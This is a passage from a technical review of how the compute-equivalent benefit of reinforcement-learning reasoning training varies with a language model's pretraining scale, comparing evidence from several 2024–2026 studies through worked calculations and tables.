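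The August 2025 estimate probably used these same compute figures, which Epoch AI inferred from scores using an older curve. If so, the estimate is partly circular, because part of the GPT curve reproduces the older one. The fitted curve also has to be extrapolated past the largest GPT model with a figure on the list, GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A multiple of 10 for GPT-4o means an effective compute of 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about six times that of GPT-4.5 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI accepts that very large multiples may refer to training runs that couldn't happen, because there isn't enough text for them.

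DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would make a better test because this pair has the most useful difference in scale from the others, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret. The estimate for R1 implies that pretraining V3, its base model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thirteenth of the figure for GPT-4o (own arithmetic), and R1 scored about the same as o1. However, Epoch AI had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve. DeepSeek had also trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. R1 itself went through SFT as well as RL.

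### A controlled comparison of 1B and 4B models

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, avoided most of these problems by training their own models. They pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and saved copies (checkpoints) along the way. They then applied RL to each checkpoint without any SFT first, rewarding the model mainly for reaching the right final answer to mathematics problems. Each run continued until performance stopped improving, so differences between checkpoints should not come from cutting RL short.

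RL worked on easy problems even early in pretraining. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, it raised the score of a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining from about 2% to about 18%. RL was less effective on MATH, a test of competition problems, and there Bansal and colleagues tried two changes to pretraining. They trained a 4B model on the same 50-billion-token mix and another 1B model with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning.

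The 4B model scored higher than the 1B model both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. The extra mathematics text did raise the gain substantially.

Pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the original 1B model, 1.2 × 10²¹ for the 4B model and 3.6 × 10²⁰ for the 1B model with extra text (own arithmetic, using the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token). Quadrupling compute by using a larger model did not increase the gain, but adding 20% by training on well-chosen extra text did, so the multiple can't depend on pretraining compute alone. Any claim that the multiple is constant has to be limited to a given mix of pretraining data, and developers usually change the mix from one generation of models to the next.

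More pretraining on relevant data does not always increase the gain. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that varied how many hard problems the model saw in pretraining. RL helped most when the model had seen some of them, adding more than 22 points at pass@128 on still harder problems, but helped only modestly once pretraining covered much of the material. The two results are compatible if RL helps most when a model is partly competent and the 1B model in *RL Excursions* had not yet reached that point on MATH.

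### What equal gains imply for the multiple

Bansal and colleagues plot the gains on MATH but don't tabulate them. The only numbers given in text come from accounts of an earlier version of the work, which used only the 1B model. In one of these, the blog post *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, Bansal (2026) reports that RL consistently added 5 to 10 points at pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32.

Denain found that accuracy on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of MATH, rises by around 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, though the trend is noisy. At that rate, those gains of 5 to 10 points are equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.0 to 3.9 (own arithmetic). The training half of the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 3.2, on a base model with roughly 100,000 times the compute. This similarity is probably the most striking numerical evidence for a constant multiple.

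This estimate is weak, though, because the 17-point slope describes much larger models, and a 1B model near the bottom of the scale may improve far more slowly. If its slope were 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gains would correspond to a multiple of 10 to 100 (own arithmetic).

Telling whether the multiple grows or shrinks between the 1B and 4B models requires an assumption about the shape of the base models' curve, but not a slope borrowed from elsewhere. Suppose RL adds 7.5 points to the 1B model. The table gives the gain each rule then predicts for the 4B model under two hypothetical curves (own arithmetic). One is a straight line that rises 17 points per tenfold increase in compute. The other is a logistic curve that rises one logit per tenfold increase, with the 1B model at 10% before RL.

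| Rule for effective compute | Gain for the 4B model, straight line | Gain for the 4B model, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Constant multiple | 7.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Fixed amount of extra compute | 2.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Proportional to C^1.1 | 8.5 points | 12.3 points |

If the true gain for the 4B model is also 7.5 points, the straight line gives a constant multiple of about 2.8. With the logistic curve, the multiple falls from 4.4 to 2.9, because the 4B model starts where the base curve is steeper, so the same gain in points corresponds to less compute. Equal gains are evidence against the additive reading, which predicts a clearly smaller gain on either curve, but they don't show whether the multiple is constant or shrinks slowly.

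Telling a constant multiple from a growing one is no easier, since their predictions differ by only about one point, partly because a fourfold difference in compute is small. Also, any rule with two adjustable numbers will fit two sizes perfectly, so the experiment can't show whether the data follow a line.

The 4B model also falls somewhat short of the larger base model that the definition of the multiple requires, because it was trained on too little text. By the rule that Bansal and colleagues use, a 1B model makes best use of its compute with about 20 billion tokens, and a 4B model would need about 80 billion (own arithmetic). The 1B model was therefore trained on 2.5 times its recommended amount, and the 4B model on less than two thirds of its own. With more text, the 4B model would have had a higher base score, and its gain from RL might also have been different.

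The 1B checkpoints cover a wider range of compute than the two sizes do, about twelvefold between 4 and 50 billion tokens. A gain that stays between 5 and 10 points during pretraining fits a roughly constant multiple, but the gain could also double within that range. RL was erratic on GSM8K before about 10 billion tokens, and *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), the project page for the earlier version, explains that the researchers ran RL four times on these early checkpoints and reported the best result. Reporting the best run inflates the gains at the low end, which could hide later growth.

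The researchers also gave base checkpoints eight solved examples in the prompt and gave the trained models none. This is sensible, since a base model needs examples to learn the answer format, but the measured gain may include differences unrelated to mathematical ability. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models and call testing this essential future work.

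### Five sizes of distilled model

A related experiment covers a wider range of model sizes but uses distillation instead of RL. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B to 14B on the outputs of one large teacher model. The teacher answered every prompt twice, once directly and once with its reasoning written out. One set of students learned from the direct answers and the other from the answers with reasoning, so only the form of the training examples differed.

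Their table of scores can be used to estimate how much larger a direct-answer student would have to be to match a reasoning student. The estimates below are for students trained on general-purpose prompts and come from interpolating between neighboring model sizes on a logarithmic scale (own arithmetic). If the Qwen2.5 models were all pretrained on the same amount of text, these size ratios are also ratios of pretraining compute.

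| Type of test | 0.5B student | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 3.7 | 6.3 | 4.2 | over 2 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 2.2 | 3.8 | over 4.7 | over 2 |
| General, multiple-choice | below 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | over 2 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 | over 2 |

The multiple rises between 0.5B and 3B on three of the four types of test, and it at least doubles on open-ended mathematics. It shows no clear direction on the fourth type, general open-ended tests. The figures for 7B are only lower bounds, because the 7B reasoning student beat the largest direct-answer student on every type of test. For 14B, there is no larger student to compare with.

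This is some evidence against a constant multiple for small models. It doesn't carry over easily to RL, where the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying a teacher. A very small model may be unable to follow long reasoning written by a much larger one. Boizard and colleagues found that small students often produced long, unproductive answers, and that wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones. The multiple could rise while models are too small to use reasoning and then level off, so a constant might still describe larger models well.

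### Estimates from 2026

More recent work measures the effect of reasoning models as a change in the pace of progress and does not convert it into pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability over time. On three of them, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

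Another Epoch AI analysis compares the best models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Over two years, the difference is 16 points (own arithmetic).

A constant multiple would raise the trend line without changing its slope, so it would explain the jump but not, on its own, the faster trend. So the August 2025 figure of 10, which describes the first generation of reasoning models, may well be too low for later ones.

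That still doesn't show how the multiple depends on the base model. The horizontal axis in these analyses is time, and developers were changing several things at once. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, reasoning tokens and more compute for answering all arrived within the same few months, so its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models doesn't separate the effects of these changes. If developers kept scaling up RL and letting models think for longer, reasoning models would pull ahead even if a fixed amount of RL and thinking gave the same multiple on every base model.

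## The view that the multiple grows with the base model

The multiple may not be constant, because RL reinforces good attempts that the model already makes occasionally, and a stronger base model makes more of them.

### Why a stronger base might gain more

RL methods for reasoning often have the model attempt each problem several times, for example 16. Training encourages the attempts that scored above the group's average and discourages the rest. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results by dropping such problems from each batch.

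A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of its attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing both right and wrong answers in a group of 16. The chance rises to 15% if it solves the problem on 1% of attempts, and to 81% at 10% (own arithmetic). Extra pretraining that takes a model from 0.1% to 1% on hard problems therefore barely changes its pass@1, but gives RL about nine times as many useful groups.

DeepSeek-AI (2025) explains its results in *DeepSeek-R1* similarly. The base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL could pick out the good ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) goes further and describes RL as "fundamentally bounded" by what the base model can already do.

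Reliability matters more as reasoning gets longer. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve the problem on 0.5% of attempts, compared with 61% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time (own arithmetic). RL that teaches both models to attempt long solutions will help the more reliable model far more. Real models can do better by catching their mistakes, as DeepSeek's model learned to do during RL, but a weak model is probably worse at that too.

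A strong base model only has this advantage if developers can keep finding harder problems, because a model that solves a problem 99% of the time produces mixed groups of right and wrong answers as rarely as one that solves it 1% of the time.

### Large and small language models

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with RL compute when the base model stays fixed. They trained mainly on mathematics problems and tested on 1,000 problems they had held back. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

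R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which RL has delivered half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. On an 8B model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

They also ran the same method on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. Its fitted values can be compared with those of a standard run on the 8B model:

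| Base model | Ceiling A | Steepness B | C_mid, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Scout's ceiling is ten points higher, with an error margin of about two points, and Scout overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the RL compute. This fits the view that stronger bases gain more from RL. But Scout's curve isn't steeper relative to its total gain, and Scout took longer to reach the halfway point.

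The more serious problem is that Khatri and colleagues tabulate A, B and C_mid but not R₀, the score before RL. If Scout was already ten points ahead before RL, RL would eventually add the same number of points to both models. Converting those points into a multiple would also require scores for a series of models without RL. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws that cover both pretraining and RL to future work.

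The ceiling also depends on how the RL is done. In an earlier version of the method, higher numerical precision in the final layer raised the 8B model's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, almost as much as switching to Scout did. Allowing longer answers raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. A comparison of base models could therefore easily reflect differences in how well the RL method suits each one.

DeepSeek applied RL directly to V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Pass@1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That gain of 62 points is much larger than the 5 to 10 points that Bansal and colleagues got from a 1B model on MATH. However, the tests are different, and part of DeepSeek's gain comes from longer answers.

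DeepSeek also tried RL on smaller base models, including Qwen2.5-32B. Distilling R1 into a small model worked better than running RL on the small model directly, and DeepSeek concluded that further progress may need stronger base models. People often cite this result as evidence that RL needs a large base model.

It is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining compute, however. Alibaba reports pretraining the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would mean about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32B model. V3-Base, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (own arithmetic). The "small" base has fewer parameters but did not use less compute, so any difference in what RL achieved must come from something else, such as the data, the design or the RL itself.

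### A controlled experiment in chess

The best evidence for a growing multiple comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, wanted to vary pretraining and RL together, which is too expensive with ordinary language models. They built a small copy of the usual training process instead:

1. **Pretraining.** Models of ten sizes, from 5M to 1B parameters, learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The researchers used 11 compute budgets between 6.5 × 10¹⁶ and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
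2. **SFT.** The models then trained on 33,000 chess puzzles with artificial "reasoning". A pretrained model had generated several possible continuations for each puzzle, and a chess engine had picked the best one as the answer. The reasoning consists entirely of chess moves, with no words.
3. **RL.** Finally, the models attempted a different set of puzzles, eight times each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

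The RL stage covered four of the ten sizes (20M, 50M, 200M and 680M), each with several amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations. The pretraining budgets span a thousandfold range, while the two model sizes in Bansal and colleagues' experiment differ by a factor of four.

Most of the RL runs were too short to reach the ceiling of an S-shaped curve, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the part they could see. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this choice for language models. It reports that the S-shaped curve and the straight line both fit well, that the plateau typically appears only late in training, and that predictions in mathematics are reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit.

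The resulting law gives the score after RL, R, as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

- L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games that the model has not seen.
- f(L) is the score after a fixed reference amount of RL, C_ref, which Shen and colleagues set at 10²⁰ FLOP.
- C_RL is the RL compute actually used.
- g(N, T) is the RL slope, the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T.

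They fitted the law to pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. At pass@16, the larger models gained little or nothing from RL. Ranking the models by pretraining loss predicted their ranking by score after RL very well. The size of the rank correlation, which is 1 when the prediction is perfect, rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. So a model that was better at predicting human moves was almost always better at puzzles after the same amount of RL.

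The RL slope also rose with the amount of pretraining (its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84), and larger models had slightly steeper slopes for the same number of tokens. Better pretraining also raised the ceiling for the 20M models, the only ones with enough RL to estimate it. Ceiling estimates ranged from 12% to 47% on a broader set of puzzles.

The law is less reliable for models larger than those used to fit it. When Shen and colleagues refitted it without the 680M models and then predicted those models' scores, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when they left out one of the smaller sizes.

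### Why a steeper RL slope is not enough

The slope measures what RL compute adds to the score, but the multiple also depends on what pretraining compute would add. A rising slope is therefore not enough to show that the multiple grows.

Suppose RL adds 4 points to a small base and 8 points to a large one, and that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would add 8 points to the small base. The multiple for the small base is then 10^(4/8), or 3.2. The multiple for the large base depends on its own gain from pretraining (own arithmetic):

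| Points the large base would gain from ten times the pretraining | Multiple for the large base |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 2.5 |

RL adds twice as many points to the large base in every row, but the multiple can grow, stay the same or shrink.

If every base model gets exactly 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the second term of the joint law is zero, so the slope g has no effect and the score after RL is f(L). Whether the multiple grows then depends on how f(L) compares with the scores of models without RL.

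### Calculating the multiple from the chess results

Shen and colleagues don't report a compute-equivalent gain, but their appendices contain enough to estimate one. They fit the score before RL as R₀ = 14.62 × 10^(−4.30L) and the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL as f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85e^(−12.85L).

They also fit pretraining loss as a function of model size and tokens, with a minimum loss of 0.412 that no amount of pretraining removes. With the best division of compute between size and tokens, their exponents imply that the loss above this minimum falls in proportion to C^−0.252 (own derivation). The multiple then follows in three steps:

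1. Choose a base model with loss L and calculate its score after RL, f(L).
2. Find the lower loss, L′, at which a model without RL would reach the same score.
3. Convert the two losses into a ratio of compute, ((L − 0.412)/(L′ − 0.412))^(1/0.252).

The table applies these steps to five illustrative values of the loss. It also includes a smaller RL budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, for which the researchers give a separate version of f (own arithmetic throughout):

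| Loss of the base model | Pretraining compute, relative to the first row | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Multiple, 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL | Multiple, 10²⁰ FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.4% | 4.8% | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| 0.65 | 2.1 | 2.3% | 6.2% | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.60 | 5.4 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 2.2 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 19 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 3.4 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 110 | 10.4% | 24.2% | 23 | no stable value |

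The multiple changes little among the weaker bases and then grows quickly, at both RL budgets. In the last row, the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL is just below 24.7%, the limit of the curve without RL. The formula gives a multiple in the millions there, but only because the fitted curves are no longer informative. For a slightly better base, no amount of pretraining alone would match the result of RL.

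The multiple grows because 10²⁰ FLOP of RL is equivalent to a roughly constant reduction in loss, of 0.08 to 0.10, for base models with losses between 0.65 and 0.50. As the loss approaches its minimum, such a reduction corresponds to an increasingly large multiple, as it does under the additive law for fine-tuning that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Chess may exaggerate this effect. The base models learn to imitate human players of all strengths, and the minimum loss reflects how unpredictable those players are. A model that imitated them perfectly would still make human mistakes, while RL rewards only the correct moves. Language models also learn to imitate people during pretraining, but the text includes worked solutions and expert writing, so imitation might take them further.

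### How much weight the calculation can bear

The weakest part of the calculation is the curve for models without RL. Pretraining loss explains about 98% of the variation in f(L) but only 70% of the variation in scores before RL. If a model with a predicted score of 10.9% on this curve actually scored 14.2%, the multiple of 36 in the fourth row would fall to about 8, and the growth up to that row would disappear (own arithmetic). An error in the other direction would make the growth faster.

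The uncertainty in the minimum loss matters less. Moving the minimum loss by one standard error either way changes the 36 to about 25 or 55, if everything else stays the same.

The models without RL are also a weaker baseline than they could have been. Shen and colleagues found that SFT on the answers alone gave a higher pass@1 than SFT on reasoning followed by answers, but they chose the version with reasoning because it gave larger models a higher pass@16. The multiples in the table would probably be lower if measured against SFT on the answers alone. Whether they would still grow with model size depends on how much the better baseline helps at each size.

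The way SFT extended the models to longer sequences was also flawed. Correcting it improved scores after SFT, particularly for the smaller models. That would lower the multiples of the weaker base models and make the multiple grow more steeply with the base model, unless the smaller models also did better after RL.

The reference RL budget of 10²⁰ FLOP is also unusually large, exceeding the biggest pretraining run in the study. The table holds RL compute fixed as the base model grows, but developers might increase both. Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share of compute for RL rises with the total budget.

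### Easy puzzles and the shape of the curve

The rising RL slope depends on how hard the test is. On the easiest puzzles, the 200M and 680M models quickly approached the top of their curves, and their measured slopes were low. Shen and colleagues therefore based their law on harder puzzles and describe the rising slope as a local trend that holds only when models are not close to saturation.

The S-shaped curve explains why. By their derivation, the slope at any point is proportional to

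(R − R₀)(A − R)/(A − R₀)

so it is small near the start, largest halfway up and small again near the ceiling. Take a model that starts at 0% with a ceiling of 60%. Its slope at a score of 30% is 1.8 times its slope at 10%, and at 55% the slope is little more than half what it was at 10% (own arithmetic).

This makes the rising slope harder to interpret. On hard puzzles, a better base model may appear to learn faster partly because it is nearer the middle of its curve, even if that curve has the same shape as other models' curves. On easy puzzles, the same model may appear to learn more slowly because it is nearer the top. The direct calculation avoids this problem because it doesn't use the slope, but it also relies on the harder puzzles.

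### More text or a larger model

In the chess results, the RL slope rises more when extra pretraining compute goes to tokens than when it goes to parameters. In fits that each leave out one model size, pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds between 1.6 and 1.9 points to the slope, while using ten times as many parameters adds 0.4 to 1.4 points. Either change increases pretraining compute tenfold.

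This could help explain why Bansal and colleagues saw no larger gain from RL in their 4B model than in their 1B model, since both had trained on the same amount of text. At the chess rates, quadrupling the parameters would add less than one point to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute (own arithmetic), which would be very hard to detect.

If language models behave in the same way, the RL slope should grow less when a developer adds parameters but runs out of new text than when the developer can add both. The multiple is harder to predict, because the extra parameters and text also change the scores without RL.

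### The same pattern in mathematics

To test whether the pattern extends beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1B language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web text. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and put each through the same SFT and RL, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tested the models on 500 held-out problems and on the standard tests GSM8K and MATH.

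The results on the held-out problems resembled those in chess. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the relationship became tighter with more RL. The RL slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

This makes it less likely that the rising slope is peculiar to chess, with its vocabulary of 81 tokens and a single correct solution to each puzzle. But the checkpoints cover only a twentyfold range of pretraining compute and all come from models of one size, so they can't show whether larger models have steeper slopes. Shen and colleagues call this early evidence and caution against using the chess numbers as predictions for language models.

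It also seems to conflict with the 1B experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where the gain from RL stayed similar through much of pretraining. But that experiment measured the final gain without SFT, while Shen and colleagues measured how quickly the score rose with RL compute after SFT on about 860,000 worked solutions. Both results could hold if later checkpoints learn faster but end up gaining a similar number of points, or if they gain more only after SFT has taught them to write out full solutions.

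Neither experiment settles whether the multiple grows in mathematics. To find out, researchers would need to plot the checkpoints' scores before RL against pretraining compute and repeat the calculation made here for chess. The 14 checkpoints would suit this well because they share the same model, text and RL method.

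## The view that the multiple shrinks or stops growing

RL may help a larger base model less because pretraining has already taught it some of what RL would teach. If so, the score after RL still rises with scale, but more slowly than the base model's score, and the multiple falls.

### Habits that a base model may already have

Part of the gain from RL probably comes from a few behaviors, such as giving the final answer in the expected format, writing out longer working and checking results. Small base models do these things unreliably. Larger or better-trained ones may do them more often without RL, which would leave less for RL to improve.

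Suppose a small base model could solve 40% of a set of problems but fails a quarter of those because of bad habits, so it scores 30%. A base model with ten times the pretraining compute could solve 50% and fails only 4% of those, so it scores 48%. A third, with a hundred times the compute, has no such failures and scores 60%. If RL only removes these failures, the first two models reach 40% and 50%, and the multiple is about 3.6 for the small model and 1.5 for the larger one (own arithmetic). Without RL, extra pretraining improves both ability and habits, so scores rise faster with compute than they do after RL, which has already fixed the habits.

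There is some evidence for this kind of overlap, though it concerns the amount of SFT and not the size of the base model. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1B and 4B parameters from scratch. Most went through general pretraining, continued pretraining on mathematical text, SFT on worked solutions, and RL with automatically checked answers. The gain from RL shrank as they repeated SFT on the same 100,000 examples more times, up to 32, and also as they increased the number of SFT examples from 50,000 to 400,000. Both stages used problems from the same sources, so the models had probably already learned from SFT much of what RL would otherwise have added.

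Continued pretraining had the opposite effect. Without it, RL made the model worse on some measures. As the researchers added more mathematical text, the gain from RL tended to grow. So earlier training seems to reduce the gain from RL when it resembles the RL stage, but increase the gain when it supplies knowledge that RL can use.

If developers put more worked reasoning into their pretraining text, later base models will already have more of the reasoning habits that reinforcement learning would otherwise teach. The multiple could then fall from one generation to the next even if scale itself had no effect.

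### Longer pretraining in EvoLM

Qi and colleagues report diminishing returns at every stage. The 1B model's average score on general language tests rose from about 46% after 20 billion tokens of pretraining to 52% after 80 billion, but by less than a point over the next 80 billion. More RL also helped little beyond four to eight passes over 100,000 problems, or beyond 50,000 to 100,000 different problems.

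These results describe the final scores, but the gain from RL hardly changed with the base model. On two mathematics tests, with one answer per problem, RL added between 4.4 and 6.0 points to each of the five base models Qi and colleagues compare. The best of them, a 4B model pretrained on 160 billion tokens, gained 5.8 points, from 22.0% to 27.8%.

These scores are too low for a ceiling to be limiting the gains. Measuring the gains in percentage points could instead hide some shrinkage, because below 50% the same gain in points equals fewer logits as the starting score rises. The best model gained 0.31 logits, while the other four gained between 0.37 and 0.47 (own arithmetic).

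Whether the multiple shrank depends on which models without RL it is measured against. The table gives two estimates for the 1B models. The first is how much longer a 1B model would have to train to match RL, based on the average trend between 80 and 320 billion tokens. The second also allows a switch to the better 4B model, and interpolates between that model's score and the score of the longest-trained 1B model. Both estimates compare RL with models that have had SFT, and both count the 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining (own arithmetic).

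| General pretraining of the 1B model | Score before RL | Score after RL | Multiple, training a 1B model for longer | Multiple, allowing a 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | 12.1% | 18.0% | 22 | 4.3 |
| 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 12 | 2.5 |
| 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 23 | 1.9 |

The first estimate shows no clear trend. It is high throughout because a 1B model already trained on so much text improves very little with more, so matching even a modest gain from RL seems to take a lot of extra pretraining compute. The second estimate falls by more than half. It is closer to the definition of the multiple, which requires the best use of each pretraining budget.

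That fall is measured in equivalent compute and is not caused by a ceiling on scores, but it depends heavily on one 4B model. The other 4B model, pretrained on 80 billion tokens, scored only 11.3% before RL, less than any of the 1B models in the table. Doubling the general text doubled the 4B score, which may be partly luck. The base models in the table also all have 1B parameters, so the fall may apply only to models trained past the useful point for their size. The estimate might not fall if a developer enlarged the model along with the text.

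### A comparison of three 8B models

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, also compare base models of equal size with different amounts of pretraining. They applied RL to Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, and to Qwen 3 8B, pretrained on about 36 trillion. Their best results after RL on a set of very hard mathematics problems were 3.5%, 3.9% and 84.0%, respectively.

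The model with the most pretraining did far better, but this is not strong evidence against shrinkage. Kazakov and Javat were comparing ways of updating a model's parameters during RL and give no scores from before RL, so we can't calculate the gain in points or the multiple from their results. The three models also differ in design and in the kind of text they were trained on.

The very low scores may not measure ability. Qwen 3 8B itself scored between 2% and 5% with an update method that made training collapse. Apertus and Llama may have failed to start learning under these particular settings, since RL has little to reinforce when a model almost never solves a problem. The study therefore has little bearing on how the multiple changes with scale.

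### A larger model with the same grader

An early study of RLHF found that the gain from RL clearly declined with model size. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) applied RL to models of about 9B, 32B and 200B parameters, using a learned reward model to grade the answers. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on mathematics, science and programming tests fell from 4.4 points for the 9B model to 1.9 points for the 200B model.

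The larger models' scores before RL aren't reported, so a ceiling effect can't be checked directly. But the 9B model averaged about 32% on these tests before RL. If RL raised every model's score by the same number of logits, the 200B model would have had to start at about 88% for its gain to shrink to 1.9 points (own arithmetic). That seems very unlikely for a 2024 model on tests this hard, so most of the shrinkage probably isn't due to a ceiling.

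The gain would probably also shrink with scale when measured in equivalent compute. Denain found that GPQA Diamond scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, the multiple would fall from 2.3 for the 9B model to 1.4 for the 200B model. If RL were worth a fixed amount of compute, as the additive reading holds, and the models had all seen the same amount of text, the multiple would have fallen to 1.06 (own arithmetic). So even here, the multiple seems to shrink more slowly than the additive reading predicts.

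Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate grading was the cause. As RL continued, the reward model's grades kept rising while test scores levelled off. When they trained the 9B model with four attempts per problem, replacing a 9B reward model with a 32B one raised the average gain on five tests from 1.6 to 2.8 points. A reward model of fixed size may be good enough to improve a 9B model but miss the errors of a 200B one. In that case, the gain shrank because the grader didn't improve along with the model, not because the larger model had less to learn.

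Later work on RLHF hasn't settled this. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a "positive scaling trend" with model size, but it compares a new RLHF method with an older one, so the result doesn't show how much a large model gains from RLHF as a whole. Research on reasoning now mostly uses automatically checked answers, which avoids the problem of a learned grader being too weak for the model.

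### Learning speed from 0.5B to 72B

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025; ACL proceedings, July 2026) compares the widest range of model sizes trained by RL with automatic checking. The researchers applied RL to Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems in order of increasing difficulty. They ran each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems.

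They measured the share of problems a model gets wrong, which they call test loss, L. For each model size N, the loss fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against RL compute, R, with both on logarithmic scales:

log L = −k(N) log R + E(N)

Here E(N) sets the height of the line and is not the effective compute of earlier sections. The slope k(N) is the learning efficiency, which they fit as

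k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the limit that learning efficiency approaches in very large models, and N₀ is the size at which it reaches half that limit. One fit to the base models gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1B. The table shows what these values imply. Its last column converts learning efficiency into logits, using each model's score at the end of RL (own arithmetic from the fitted values):

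| Model size | Learning efficiency, k | Fall in errors from ten times the RL compute | Gain in logits from ten times the RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 1% | 0.16 |
| 3B | 0.025 | 6% | 0.32 |
| 7B | 0.047 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 14B | 0.070 | 15% | 0.36 |
| 32B | 0.096 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 72B | 0.114 | 23% | 0.43 |

Learning efficiency never falls in these results. It rises by 37% between 14B and 32B but by only 19% between 32B and 72B, a similar proportional increase in size, and the formula allows at most another 18% beyond 72B.

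Much of the rise in k comes from the choice of measure. A model that solves 7% of problems gets 93% wrong, so even a large relative improvement in its score barely reduces its errors. Measured in logits, learning speed less than triples over the whole range, while k rises 23-fold. This speed also rises more slowly after 32B, but the differences are small enough that errors in the fit could explain them.

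Fitting the formula can't test whether learning efficiency levels off, because the formula has a limit for any positive values of K_max and N₀. The data do place that limit close enough to matter, which the formula didn't guarantee. But the largest model in the series is 72B, and Tan and colleagues say they couldn't check the trend beyond it. When the fit uses only models up to 32B, the estimate of N₀ rises from 13B to 17B for base models and from 17B to 28B for the instruction-tuned versions.

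The same formulas fit Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, but the limit is lower. They give the 70B Llama model a learning efficiency of about 0.077, slightly below the 0.083 of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model less than half its size (own arithmetic). Size therefore only partly determines how quickly a model learns from RL.

### Why learning efficiency is not the multiple

Like the RL slope in the chess experiment, learning efficiency (k) can be converted to a multiple only if we also know how quickly errors fall with more pretraining. If errors without RL are proportional to C^−p, where C is pretraining compute, then ten times the RL compute reduces errors as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(k/p) (own derivation).

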